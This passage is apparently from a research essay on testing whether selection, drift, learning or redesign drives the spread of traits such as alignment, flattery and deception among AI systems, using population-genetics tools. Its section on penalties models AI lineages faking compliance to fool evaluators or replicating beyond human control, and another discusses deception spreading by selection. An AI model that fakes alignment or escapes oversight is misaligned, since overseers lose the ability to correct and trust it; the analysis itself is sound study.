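These numbers assume that instances in a lineage act independently. Lo and Zhao also work out the case where all instances of a lineage act alike in each generation. A lineage then can't hedge by mixing aligned and unaligned behavior, so selection favors either full alignment or none. In the example, it favors full alignment only above an accuracy of about 88%. At 85%, independent instances would evolve towards an aligned share of 30% and coordinated ones towards zero, so a researcher who applied the formula for independent instances to copies that behave alike would make the wrong prediction.

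The definition of targeting accuracy, s, is also restrictive, because no single value can describe a cloud provider that restores 95% of aligned instances and 90% of self-directed ones. Measuring the two rates separately would avoid this problem.

The most questionable assumption is that alignment reduces the number of copies an AI gets in normal times. Cowen's point about AIs that please people suggests the reverse for many products, since users pay for help and the revenue buys more copies. Lo and Zhao allow for this with a reward B, the extra copies that people finance in normal times, as a fraction of a self-directed instance's usual number. Selection favors full alignment once (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is accuracy and c is the share of copies lost to alignment. If accuracy is 90% and the loss is 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough, regardless of shocks. The model's prediction therefore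 depends heavily on alignment's net effect on copying, whose size Lo and Zhao choose rather than derive.

Lo and Zhao's results on human survival have a similar weakness. They assume that self-directed AI activity reduces human population growth, so part of the danger is assumed rather than derived. If a unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, and AI's influence grows without limit, more than one third of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, and selection favored enough alignment in 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20% in normal times, this rose to 36.4%. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration and warn against reading the percentages as probabilities.

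### Penalties that favor faking

People can also restrict AIs that misbehave. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance that evaluators classify as self-directed loses a fraction of its copies, called the penalty. Evaluators sometimes penalize instances that are not self-directed and miss some that are. A lineage can comply, ignore the rules, spend resources to look aligned, or spend resources to replicate where people cannot stop it.

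In their example, complying reduces the number of copies by 10%, faking compliance by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misclassify 10% of instances. With a penalty of 10%, lineages that ignore the rules grow fastest. With a penalty of 30%, compliant lineages grow fastest, at 87.3% of the unrestricted rate, compared with 85% for fakers. With a penalty of 90%, compliant lineages lose so many copies to misclassification that their rate drops to 81.9%, and fakers grow fastest. Compliant lineages grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

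This result assumes that faking is no easier than complying, since otherwise no penalty would favor compliance. It also assumes that evaluators sometimes make mistakes; without them, no penalty would be too strong. Lo and Zhao further assume that fakers are never caught, which makes faking look better than it would if evaluators caught even a few.

Alignment that depends on penalties may not last once people lose control over copying. If people then help all AIs equally and alignment reduces fitness by 5%, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by about 5% relative to a self-directed one in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, the ratio of the aligned lineage's size to the self-directed one's falls to about 8% of its starting value.

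### How fast selection and learning work

The long-run outcome may be centuries away. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases where control ended, and found that populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the case, to come close to the share of aligned AIs that selection favored. Even if a generation lasts only three months, 600 generations take 150 years. When data cover only a few years, the direction and rate of change are better tests than the final mix.

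The speed of adaptation can also help distinguish selection from learning. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), models a population after its environment changes. Each individual inherits a probability of choosing one of two actions, and the change raises the best probability from 40% to 60%. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already has the new best probability. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth caused by the change. It takes 22 if the other individuals also learn, closing a tenth of their remaining gap to the best probability each generation and passing the improvement on. It takes about 6 if they also try a variant of their behavior each generation before learning.

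With selection alone, a trait's few initial carriers have to multiply until they make up most of the population. The formulas imply that each tenfold drop in the carriers' initial share adds about 28 generations. With learning, the time the trait takes to spread has an upper limit, even if there are no carriers at the start. A trait that spreads just as fast from a tiny minority as from a large one is therefore probably spreading through learning.

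The companion paper also covers an evaluator that rewards the wrong behavior. Learners reach the wrong target faster when they try more variants, while selection slowly replaces them with individuals who behave correctly. Selection corrects the problem here because Lo and Zhao assume that correct behavior leads to more offspring, whereas Harris assumes that deception leads to more offspring, so selection spreads deception in his model. Only data on copying can show which assumption fits a given population of AIs.

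### Measurements that could contradict the models

An observation can show that a theorem's assumptions do not hold in a particular population, but it cannot refute the theorem itself. Many of the results describe what happens after unlimited time, so testing them requires a time limit.

| Result | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness approaches its maximum if unchanged copies of old designs persist | Computing power given to each version's descendants, and how long old versions stay in use | Average fitness keeps falling although old versions remain available |
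| Deception reaches its maximum if it adds to fitness | Extra successors of deceptive systems, compared with equally capable honest ones | Deceptive systems have no extra successors, or have them without becoming more common |
| A mixture of aligned and self-directed behavior grows fastest | Net cost of alignment in normal times, and growth after shared failures | Aligned lineages grow at least as fast as others in normal times, or gain no ground after failures |
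| Alignment disappears below a threshold of targeting accuracy | How often people restore or fund each kind of system | Aligned systems leave more copies although people treat both kinds alike |
| Strong penalties favor faking | Evaluators' error rate, and the costs of faking and complying | Penalties pass the predicted upper limit and honest systems still leave more copies than fakers |
| Selection takes longer when carriers start out rare | Carriers' initial share, and generations until the trait is common | Rare traits spread as fast as common ones although no system learns or changes |

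The shock rate is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that eliminated every AI instance except those people restored. The net disadvantage of alignment is easier to study, because a researcher can compare how many copies aligned and unaligned but otherwise similar systems leave in ordinary use.

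## Choosing the population and counting its generations

The models of Harris and of Lo and Zhao measure success in copies and time in generations. To apply them to real AI systems, a researcher has to decide what counts as an individual and when a new generation begins. These decisions determine how large an advantage a trait needs before selection can outweigh chance.

### Five possible populations

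A tester can choose among at least five populations.

| Population | What people copy | How faithful the copies are | Members | Length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model lines | Code, data, training methods and sometimes parameters | Low to moderate, because developers redesign each model | About five to ten | Three months to a year |
| Open-weight derivatives | Parameters | Exact for a download, lower after more training or merging | Over three million | Days to months |
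| System prompts and agent templates | Text and configuration files | Exact until someone edits them | Hundreds or thousands in one library | Hours to weeks |
| Personas | Posted prompts, transcripts and stored memories | Low, because the same text can produce another character on another model | Unknown until someone collects the posts | Days to weeks |
| Firms | Staff, routines and business plans | Low | A handful at the frontier | Years |

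*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) gives the figure of three million for the number of models on the website Hugging Face. Most are further-trained versions, imitations or mixtures of a few foundation models. Lo and Zhao estimated the generation length for frontier lines. The other sizes and times are rough guesses that a tester would have to replace with counts.

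Digital copying can be more exact than biological copying. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per generation in animals, plants and fungi. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model that copies itself can set its mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do. Exact copying passes on existing differences but creates no new ones, so selection stops once one variant has replaced the others.

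Copying through training is much less exact. Gilestro trained small networks on the output of their predecessors, generation after generation. Networks that generate sequences began to produce items they had never seen in training. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. A trait could therefore spread among models trained on each other's output because the copying process favors it, even if no model has more successors than another.

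Firms are the hardest of the five to treat as a population. Hendrycks's argument about competition is largely about them, but a successful firm usually grows instead of producing new firms. Boudry and Friederich consider growth without clear reproduction, such as the growth of empires, a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Firms also hire each other's staff, so a firm's traits can come from many sources.

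*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) treats another population as the one evolving, published papers and their code. It also considers scientists and leaves open which is right. It adds that knowing which algorithms did not survive would help, because natural selection works by elimination. Similar information would help with every population in the table. For example, a tester cannot tell from a list of popular prompts whether flattery helped them spread without also knowing how common flattery was among the prompts that nobody copied.

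Counting running copies can also give the wrong population size. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If such agents all run on one model, they count as one individual for any trait stored in the model's parameters, because they share those parameters and the developer can retire them together. For a trait stored in each agent's own memory, they could count as 10,000 individuals.

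### Effective population size

Chance has more influence in small populations, just as the share of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. Biologists compare a real population with an idealized one in which each new member copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The *effective population size*, Ne, is the size of the idealized population that would drift, or change by chance, as much as the real one does.

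Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, give a formula for traits that people copy from one another. It applies to a haploid population, meaning one where each member has a single parent, and it assumes that the population stays the same size:

Ne = (N − 1) / σ²

- N is the number of members.
- σ² is the variance in how many copies each member leaves. In the idealized population it is about 1, so Ne is about N.

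A tester also needs the *selection coefficient*, s, which is the fractional advantage of a trait's carriers in each generation. If carriers leave 1.2 copies for every copy that others leave, s is 0.2. *Molecular Population Genetics* places the border between drift and selection where Ne times s equals 1, with drift dominating below that value and selection above it. The change is gradual, so a convincing test needs a value well above 1.

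With five frontier lines and an Ne of 5, the border between drift and selection is an advantage of 20% per generation. If one of the five lines has a trait that gives no advantage, the trait has a 20% chance of eventually spreading to all five. With a 20% advantage, the chance is about 37%, so the trait is still more likely to disappear than to spread to all five. Even if lines with the trait left twice as many successors as the others, it would disappear about a quarter of the time.

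This description fits real frontier lines poorly, because a developer normally bases a new model on its own previous one, so each line leaves exactly one successor. With no variance in the number of successors, Ne is infinite and there is neither drift nor selection between lines. Any change in the trait comes from within the lines. For selection to act between lines, a developer has to abandon a line or copy a rival's, or the tester has to weight each line by how much people use it.

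A few open-weight models have most of the derivatives, which strengthens drift. If 100 models produce 100 derivatives, with 91 from one model, one each from nine others, and none from the remaining 90, the variance is 81.9 and Ne is 99/81.9, or about 1.2. A trait would then need an advantage well above 83% to outweigh drift. The threshold would be about 1% if the derivatives were spread as in the idealized population. Growth of the whole population doesn't raise Ne. If every model had twice as many derivatives, Ne would still be 1.2 under the version of the formula for populations that change size.

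This calculation treats the popular model's success as unrelated to the trait. If the model has 91 derivatives because of the trait, part of the variance is due to selection. A single success cannot show whether the trait was the cause, because the model has many other traits that could explain it. The evidence would be better if several unrelated models acquired the trait separately and each then had more derivatives than similar models without it.

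A past crash in population size also lowers the effective size. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 members ten generations ago and then recovered, and its effective size is only about 92. Something similar happens to open-weight models whenever most users abandon older foundation models for a few new ones, so even a population of three million can drift quickly.

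Popular sources have the same effect on prompts. If 1,000 users each copy one of ten featured prompts at random, Ne is about 10, no matter how many other prompts the library holds. Deffner and colleagues also stress that each culturally transmitted trait has its own effective size. A tone of voice that spreads through prompts and a refusal habit that spreads through parameters need separate calculations, even when the same assistants have both.

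### What counts as a generation

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters for evolution, not the amount of time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. At Lo and Zhao's rate of one to four generations a year, an 80-year lifetime would contain only 80 to 320.

The number of generations depends on which releases are counted. Boudry and Friederich, summarizing Hendrycks's argument, give GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as an example of successive generations. For a test of selection, a release should count only if the new model could have gained or lost the trait and someone could have chosen a different model to build on. Changing only a model's price or name does not create a new generation.

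In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months later, in August 2025. The table shows how many steps there were from one main model to the next over that period. It leaves out smaller models and OpenAI's separate series of reasoning models.

| Line | Main releases | Steps between whole numbers | Steps between all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
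| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Claude, 2, 2.1, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1 | 3 | 7 |

At these rates, the 45 months from March 2023 to December 2026 would contain two to eleven generations. Lo and Zhao's cycle length gives a similar range, from about four to fifteen.

Model names are a poor guide to descent. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, for example, and a version number doesn't show whether a developer continued training an old model or started again with new parameters. The lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep would show which it did.

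A tester who changes the definition of a generation also has to change the numbers that depend on it. If a generation is shortened from a year to a quarter, an advantage of 20% per generation becomes about 4.7%. Lo and Zhao note that in their model, the greatest share of alignment that selection can favor also depends on how long a generation is.

### How far selection can move a trait

For a trait that varies by degree, biologists predict the effect of selection with the *breeder's equation*:

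R = h² × S

- S, the selection differential, is the average value of the trait among parents, weighted by how many offspring they leave, minus the average for the whole population.
- h² is the heritability. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes it as the fraction of the change within a generation that reaches the next one.
- R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next.

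A study of wild red deer, *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, shows how small the response to selection can be. Females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives, and the selection differential was 1.37 days. Heritability was 0.17, so the equation predicted that births would shift earlier by about a quarter of a day per generation, or 1.45 days over the 45-year study. The study covered about six deer generations, which is within the range for the number of frontier model generations since March 2023.

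Suppose that AI assistants agree with 40% of false statements on average, and the average is 44% when each assistant is weighted by its number of successors. The selection differential is then 4 points. If successors keep half of their parents' difference from the average, heritability is 0.5 and the response is 2 points per generation. Agreement would rise by 4 points over two generations and by 22 over eleven. If it had risen by 30 points since March 2023, selection of this strength could not explain the whole increase, even with the highest count of eleven generations.

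Both inputs to the equation, heritability and the selection differential, have to come from the population under test. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* notes that heritability describes one trait in one population at one time. A value measured in open-weight derivatives would probably be too high for frontier lines, because the derivatives mostly keep their parents' parameters. The selection differential can also depend on who does the selecting. For deer that died naturally, the equation predicted a shift of 2.04 days over the study, but for deer that people culled, it predicted almost none. A tester could likewise make separate estimates for models that developers withdrew and models that users abandoned.

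The equation also assumes that variation does not run out. Suppose five lines agree with 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of false statements. If only the 50% line left successors, all perfect copies, the average would rise from 40% to 50% in one generation and then stay there. It could rise further only if redesign, training or copying errors produced a new variant.

For a trait that a system either has or lacks, *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* gives the average change per generation in a haploid population as s × x × (1 − x), where s is the carriers' selective advantage and x is their share of the population. The change is largest when half the population has the trait and very small when almost none of it does. With a 20% advantage in a large population, a trait that starts at 10% reaches about 14% after two generations and 45% after eleven. A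 trait that starts at 1% reaches only about 7% after eleven.

Prompts go through many more generations. If users copy and edit the prompts in a library every week, a trait with a 20% advantage could go from 1% to half of the entries in about six months. Testers who want to catch selection in progress should therefore start with prompts or agent templates, provided that copying isn't concentrated on a few featured entries. The result would apply to that library, not to frontier models.

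### Whether directed variation makes up for few generations

A defender of selection arguments can reply that these calculations borrow too much from biology. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* argues that nobody can infer the speed of artificial evolution from natural selection among organisms, because artificial variation doesn't come only from tiny random mutations and code can spread worldwide in seconds. Engineers who notice a weakness can fix it in the next model without waiting for a helpful random mutation.

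This is correct about speed. In Lo and Zhao's companion model, learning and deliberate search shortened one adaptation from about 145 generations to about 6. They also find that trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, although the gain approaches a limit for hard problems.

But traits can change faster without more selection. In the example of the agreeable assistants, two generations of selection raise agreement by 4 points. If agreement rises by 20 points because engineers trained each new model to be more agreeable, the other 16 points come from design. Directed variation makes a large change in few generations more plausible, but selection accounts for less of that change.

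Engineers can still supply variation in a trait for selection to act on without aiming at that trait. For example, they might redesign assistants to give shorter answers and unintentionally produce some that flatter more than others. If the more flattering assistants then had more successors, selection would explain the spread of flattery, even though design had created the differences.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that directed engineering and borrowing between laboratories can speed up a population's progress without changing where it is heading, but that the theory of selection no longer predicts the result if engineers change the objective. The paper describes its assumptions as more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets.

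### Whether choosing within a training run is selection

Another reply is that we should count candidates for selection rather than releases. Developers try many versions of a model before they release one, and during training a model may produce millions of answers, some of which the training process reinforces and others it discourages. If each version and each answer is a candidate, selection has had far more to act on than the released models alone.

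The mathematics gives this reply some support. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points to a deep formal connection between reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evolutionary dynamics. Suppose a model gives a flattering answer with probability x and a plain one otherwise. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes x by approximately the difference in reward between the two answers, times x × (1 − x), times the size of the training step. This is the formula for selection in a haploid population, with reward in place of reproductive advantage.

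However, the same formula can describe different processes. Here the answers compete for probability inside one model. Training changes that model's behavior, but no flattering system has been copied more than a plain one. *Task Ecologies* therefore treats training within a single run as development, like the growth of an organism, and uses "selection" only for whole trained models and their lineages. By that standard, an explanation that counts answers as candidates describes learning rather than selection, and it loses its distinctive prediction.

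Choosing among finished models is different because the candidates are separate systems and the released model's successors can inherit its traits. Suppose a developer trains 20 complete versions and releases one, and the versions' rates of agreement with false statements have a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing the version that agrees most often would give a rate about 5.6 points above the average of the 20. If the developer instead chose by a test score that had a correlation of 0.3 with agreement, the expected rise would be about 1.7 points. Extra candidates make each round of selection stronger, but there is still only one round per release.

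Some methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, fit many rounds of selection into a single project. A tester can count these rounds as generations, but they are evidence about breeding, not about an undirected ecosystem.

In an experiment in *Task Ecologies*, selection changed how very small language models were trained, and each model acquired its skill with brackets by learning from that training. Each model inherited a training recipe and learned to predict programming code. The recipe set how much of the bracket-containing code the model saw with its brackets intact. Models that saw none could not tell correctly bracketed code from scrambled code, and models that saw more could do so better. When selection favored recipes whose models did well on this test, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 25 generations.

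A developer could separate these effects in the same way with its own records. It would measure a trait at the start and end of every training run, including the runs it discarded. The average change during the runs would count as learning, or as design if the developer had trained for the trait on purpose. The difference between the released model and the average finished candidate would be the selection differential. The developer could then measure the next generation to find how much of that difference it inherited.

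## Comparing a trait's rise with random drift

Suppose the share of prompts in a library that contain a flattering instruction rises from 30% to 50% in ten generations. Before asking whether flattery helped the prompts spread, a researcher needs to know how often a rise this large would happen if flattery had no effect on copying. The researcher can estimate this with a *neutral model*, which simulates a population under that assumption. The standard one is the Wright-Fisher model.

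### The Wright-Fisher model

The model follows a population with a fixed number of members, N. Each member either has the trait or lacks it. In every generation:

1. N new members replace all the old ones.
2. Each new member picks an old member at random and copies it, including the trait if the old member has it. Several new members can pick the same old one.
3. The new share of carriers becomes the starting point for the next generation.

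If the current share is p, the number of new carriers behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The share stays at p on average, but it varies around that average with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The next round of copying starts from wherever the share has landed, so these deviations accumulate. If p is the share at the start, the variance after t generations is:

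p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)^t]

The term in square brackets comes from the loss of diversity. Two new members have a 1 in N chance of copying the same parent, so the probability that two members differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. Gilestro uses the same decay formula for a simple learner retrained on samples of its parent's output, and his simulations matched it to within 0.5%. As each population becomes more uniform, populations that started out alike drift apart, and the variance measures how far apart they are.

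The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Chance rarely moves a share by more than about two standard deviations. For a trait that starts at 30% and drifts for ten generations, the results are:

| N | Standard deviation | Size of a rise from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 points | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 14 points | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 4.6 points | 4.4 standard deviations |
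| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 14 standard deviations |

With an effective population size (N) of 100, about 8% of neutral traits would rise this much or more, so drift can explain the increase. Drift stops being a plausible explanation at an N of about 200, and at 10,000 it is ruled out. A library of 10,000 prompts has an N of only about 100 if nearly everyone copies from the same hundred.

The 8% figure also applies only if the researcher chose the trait in advance. Someone who tracks 100 neutral traits in a population of this size should expect about eight of them to rise by 20 points, and any of the eight would look like evidence of selection if reported alone.

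Real libraries rarely replace everything at once. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, extends the model to a body of text that language models partly rewrite each generation. If the models replace a fraction α of the text with M new copies, that generation adds α²p(1 − p)/M to the variance. A library that replaces 50 of its 100 prompts each month therefore adds half as much variance per month as one that replaces all 100. Riis also gives (1 − p)^M as the probability that a rare form is missing from the new batch. A trait found in 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 copies, even without selection against it.

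### Neutral models of culture

Researchers have applied neutral models to human culture for decades. In *Random drift and culture change* (2004), Bentley, Hahn and Shennan added innovation to random copying. At each step, a new member invents a variant with a small probability and otherwise copies someone at random. They typically simulated 250 individuals for 1,000 steps. A few variants became very popular and most stayed rare, although no variant was better than any other.

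First names in the United States and pottery motifs from Neolithic villages in Germany showed much the same pattern. The random-copying model also predicted how the distributions of male and female names would differ, based on the number of distinct names for each sex in the 1990 census. Patent citations fit the model less well, perhaps because the rules require applicants to cite relevant patents. In AI, a few open-weight models have most of the derivatives, and random copying can produce that kind of inequality without any difference in quality.

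A good fit does not prove that a trait is neutral. Bentley and colleagues warn that selection can look just like drift if its direction keeps changing. Later work tracked early Neolithic pottery from Central Europe over time and found that neutral copying described the changes poorly. Bentley and colleagues also point out that the variants present in a population can be neutral even when other possible variants would not be. For example, parents may choose almost at random among acceptable names and still avoid most possible ones. Similarly, differences in politeness among popular assistants might not affect copying, even if users would immediately abandon a rude one.

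A neutral model can also help identify changes that drift doesn't explain. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying explained the distribution of breeds' popularity in the United States in each of 50 years. A few breeds had much larger shifts in popularity than the model predicted, and those shifts need another explanation.

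The closest study of AI is *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026). It uses the record left by AI agents that took timed tests in June 2026 and helped each other by writing on a public wiki. The agents chose their own usernames, mostly by combining words such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". In the neutral model, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from one of the last 30 names with a probability of 93% and inventing it otherwise.

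The model produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the record, and its most common piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% innovation rate to match those two numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger evidence is that the model also reproduced the rest of the distribution, and that agents used a word about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. If agents had preferred a word, they would have used it more often than its share of those names.

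Usernames are harmless, and the agents imitated each other's text instead of inheriting parameters. A literature search found no study that compares the rise of a harmful trait in model lineages with a neutral model.

### The frequency increment test

The Wright-Fisher formula requires an estimate of N, which is often the hardest number to get. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, avoid this with the *frequency increment test*. It uses how erratically the trait's share moves to judge how strong drift is. For each interval between two surveys, the researcher calculates a scaled change:

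Y = (change in share) / √[2p(1 − p) × generations elapsed]

Here p is the share at the start of the interval. The scaling makes changes comparable when they start from different shares or span different lengths of time. Under drift, the values of Y scatter around zero. The researcher then applies an ordinary t-test to see whether their average is too far from zero:

t = (average of Y) / (standard deviation of Y / √L)

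L is the number of intervals, and the result has L − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a researcher surveys the prompt library every two generations and finds flattery in 30%, 34%, 37%, 42%, 46% and 50% of prompts. Then t is 12.8, and drift alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 0.02% of the time. If the surveys had instead found 30%, 45%, 33%, 52%, 38% and 50%, t would be 0.6, and drift alone would produce a value at least that far from zero 57% of the time. Both series rise by 20 points, but the second fluctuates so much that drift could easily explain its rise.

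For the same reason, the researcher should not use the share among all prompts ever uploaded. Old entries stay in that total and smooth out fluctuations, so drift can look like a steady trend.

In simulations with 10,000 individuals, the test was good at detecting selection once N times the selection coefficient exceeded about 10. It loses power when selection is very strong, because the trait can take over between surveys. Feder and colleagues also tried the test on three yeast mutations that were probably all beneficial, and it detected selection on two. They thought all three were beneficial partly because mutations in the same genes had spread independently in several populations, which is evidence that a test on one series doesn't use. AI researchers could likewise check whether similar traits spread in several prompt libraries that don't copy from each other. They could apply the test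 with only two surveys per library by pooling the changes from several libraries, as Feder and colleagues did with replicate measurements of yeast.

### Drift and selection in English grammar

The best-known use of the test outside biology is *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017). They counted both past-tense forms of 36 English verbs, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. The test rejected drift for six verbs. Four were becoming irregular ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two regular ("weaved" and "smelled"). If all 36 verbs were changing only by drift, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about two false positives, so perhaps two of the six are mistakes. Newberry and colleagues therefore give a false-discovery rate of 30%.

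Drift was enough to explain the change in most of the verbs, including the shift from "spilt" to "spilled", which earlier researchers had described as regularization. Among the verbs that best fitted drift, rare ones drifted more than common ones, just as small populations drift more than large ones.

The test gave mixed results for the word "do", which English speakers gradually added to questions and negative sentences. It rejected drift for statements such as "They don't say" and commands such as "Don't say that!", but not for questions such as "Do they say?". Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favored it elsewhere for consistency. Chance and selection can contribute to different stages of one change. The test also rejected drift for both steps in the change from "Ic ne secge" to "I say not".

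When a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, linguists often treat this S-shaped curve as evidence that something favors the form. Newberry and colleagues show that drift can also produce such a curve when a researcher groups the data into a few periods. In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) likewise obtained S-curves from learners with no preference for either variant. An S-shaped adoption curve for an AI trait is therefore poor evidence of selection.

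The increment test's results also depend on how the data are grouped. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of dividing the 200 years into periods. Under most divisions, the test identified three to seven verbs as under selection, so the overall conclusion held, but the verbs were not always the same. For example, the test rejected drift for "sneak" under almost every division that gave periods similar amounts of data, but under none that gave them equal lengths. Only four verbs came out as selected under most divisions, and none did under all 13.

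Karjus and colleagues then simulated 200 generations of pure drift. The test wrongly rejected drift in 5% of the simulations when they used every generation, which is the expected rate, and in 11% when they grouped the generations into 20 periods. They also constructed a series in which the test rejected drift for the whole series but not for either end alone. When a variant rose and then fell, the test did not reject drift over the full series, even though each half alone would have indicated selection.

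These problems are probably worse for AI, where records are shorter and a researcher can group them by week, quarter or model release. A result that appears under only one grouping is weak evidence.

### A procedure for an AI trait

A simulation built for the population being studied is more flexible than either formula because it can include innovation, changes in population size and how the researcher collected the data. The procedure has six steps.

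1. **Define the trait.** The researcher writes down a scoring rule and applies it unchanged to every date. In the verb data, many late uses of "spilt" were adjectives, as in "spilt milk", and did not compete with "spilled" at all. A count of the word "great" in prompts could go wrong in the same way, since it might be praise for the user or part of a recipe.
2. **Fix the time periods.** The researcher chooses them before seeing the trend, then repeats the analysis with others and reports every result. Karjus and colleagues suggest roughly 100 observations or more per period.
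3. **Estimate the effective population size.** This comes from how unequally members leave copies. Traits with no plausible effect on copying, such as the use of a particular bullet symbol, provide a check. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, uses independent reference genes in this way to allow for changes in population size. If the bullet symbol's share also swings by 20 points, drift is strong.
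4. **Add innovation.** The researcher compares copies with their sources and counts how often editing adds the trait and how often it removes it.
5. **Simulate.** A computer runs the population thousands of times from the real starting share, with no effect of the trait on copying. It then samples and groups the simulated data exactly as the researcher did the real data.
6. **Compare.** The researcher finds the fraction of runs in which the trait rises at least as much as it really did.

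Suppose users of the prompt library add flattery to 2% of their copies of plain prompts and remove it from 1% of their copies of flattering ones. Without selection, the average share of flattering prompts would rise from 30% to about 40% after ten generations. If the effective population size is 100, drift raises the share to at least 50% in about a fifth of runs. If it is 10,000, the ten-point gap between 40% and 50% is more than seven standard deviations, so drift and biased editing at these rates together cannot explain the rise.

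### Why rejecting drift does not establish selection

Rejecting drift means that something pushed the trait in one direction, but it does not show what did. For example, Newberry and colleagues count as selection any bias that leads speakers to adopt one form over another. They propose that "dove" may have spread because it rhymes with "drove", which people said more often once they had cars. Speakers who invent "dove" by analogy are producing a new variant rather than copying an existing one more often. Under the definitions used for AI here, that would count as mutation bias.

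A small mutation bias can substantially raise a trait's share without selection. If 3.3% of the copies made from prompts without flattery acquire it in each generation, and no copies lose it, the share of prompts with flattery rises from 30% to 50% in ten generations. Selection alone would produce the same rise if prompts with flattery left 8.8% more copies per generation than others. In a large population, a test against a neutral model without mutation would reject drift in both cases.

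AI systems have such biases, and researchers can measure them. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The corresponding figure was 5% for an expression that agents had coined on the wiki. Gilestro reproduced the biases of his trained networks by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step. A developer can estimate the bias for a trait such as flattery by having a model copy and edit prompts many times without choosing among the results.

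A popular base model can cause a different error. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that is excellent at coding but tends to flatter. Thousands of people build on it, and the share of all derivatives that flatter rises from 30% to 50%. A test that treats the derivatives as independent will strongly reject drift, even though people selected the model for its coding and not for its flattery. Feder and colleagues assume in their test that the trait is independent of all others, which is rarely true of traits stored in the same parameters.

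One remedy is to count base models instead of derivatives. With ten base models, the standard deviation over ten generations is 37 points, and the rise is no longer surprising. Another is to compare flattering and plain derivatives of the same base model. Selection on other traits can also cause the opposite error. *The genome wide signal of linked selection in temporal data*, a post on population genetics, explains that this selection makes drift seem faster. An estimate of N from such data will be too low, and the researcher may then dismiss real selection on flattery as chance.

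Any result from a short series of surveys is easily overturned. The increment test needs at least three surveys. If these are taken five generations apart and find flattery in response to 30%, 40% and 50% of prompts, the test rejects drift with a p-value of 0.02. If the middle survey finds 43% instead, the p-value is 0.21, and a survey of a few hundred prompts can easily be off by three points. If five frontier lines copied each other at random, the standard deviation of the trait's frequency after ten generations would be 43 points, so even a rise from 30% to 100% would be within two standard deviations.

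Changes in what users want can hide a selection effect or look like one. If users want flattery for five generations and then tire of it, its share may end where it began, and a test on the whole period will then fail to reject drift. If demand for flattery grows steadily, the test will reject drift because people chose flattering prompts on purpose. The researcher cannot use the trait's share alone to distinguish this from a selection effect that nobody wanted, so they also need to test directly what users prefer.

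## Separating selection from redesign and imitation

When drift alone cannot explain a change in a trait, the Price equation shows how much of the change came from some AI systems displacing others and how much came from changes in the systems themselves. George Price published it in 1970. The calculation requires each AI family's share of the population at two dates and how strongly the family showed the trait on each date.

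### The two terms of the Price equation

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the equation in a form that suits families of AI systems:

change in the average = Σ (q′ − q) × z + Σ q′ × (z′ − z)

- z is a family's trait value at the start, such as the percentage of runs in which its models cheat, and z′ is its value at the end.
- q is the family's share of the population at the start, and q′ is its share at the end.
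- Σ means adding up the results for all families.

The first term, before the plus sign, is the *growth term*. It is the change that would have occurred if the families' shares had shifted but no family had changed its behavior. The second is the *within-lineage term*, the sum of the changes within each family, weighted by the family's final share.
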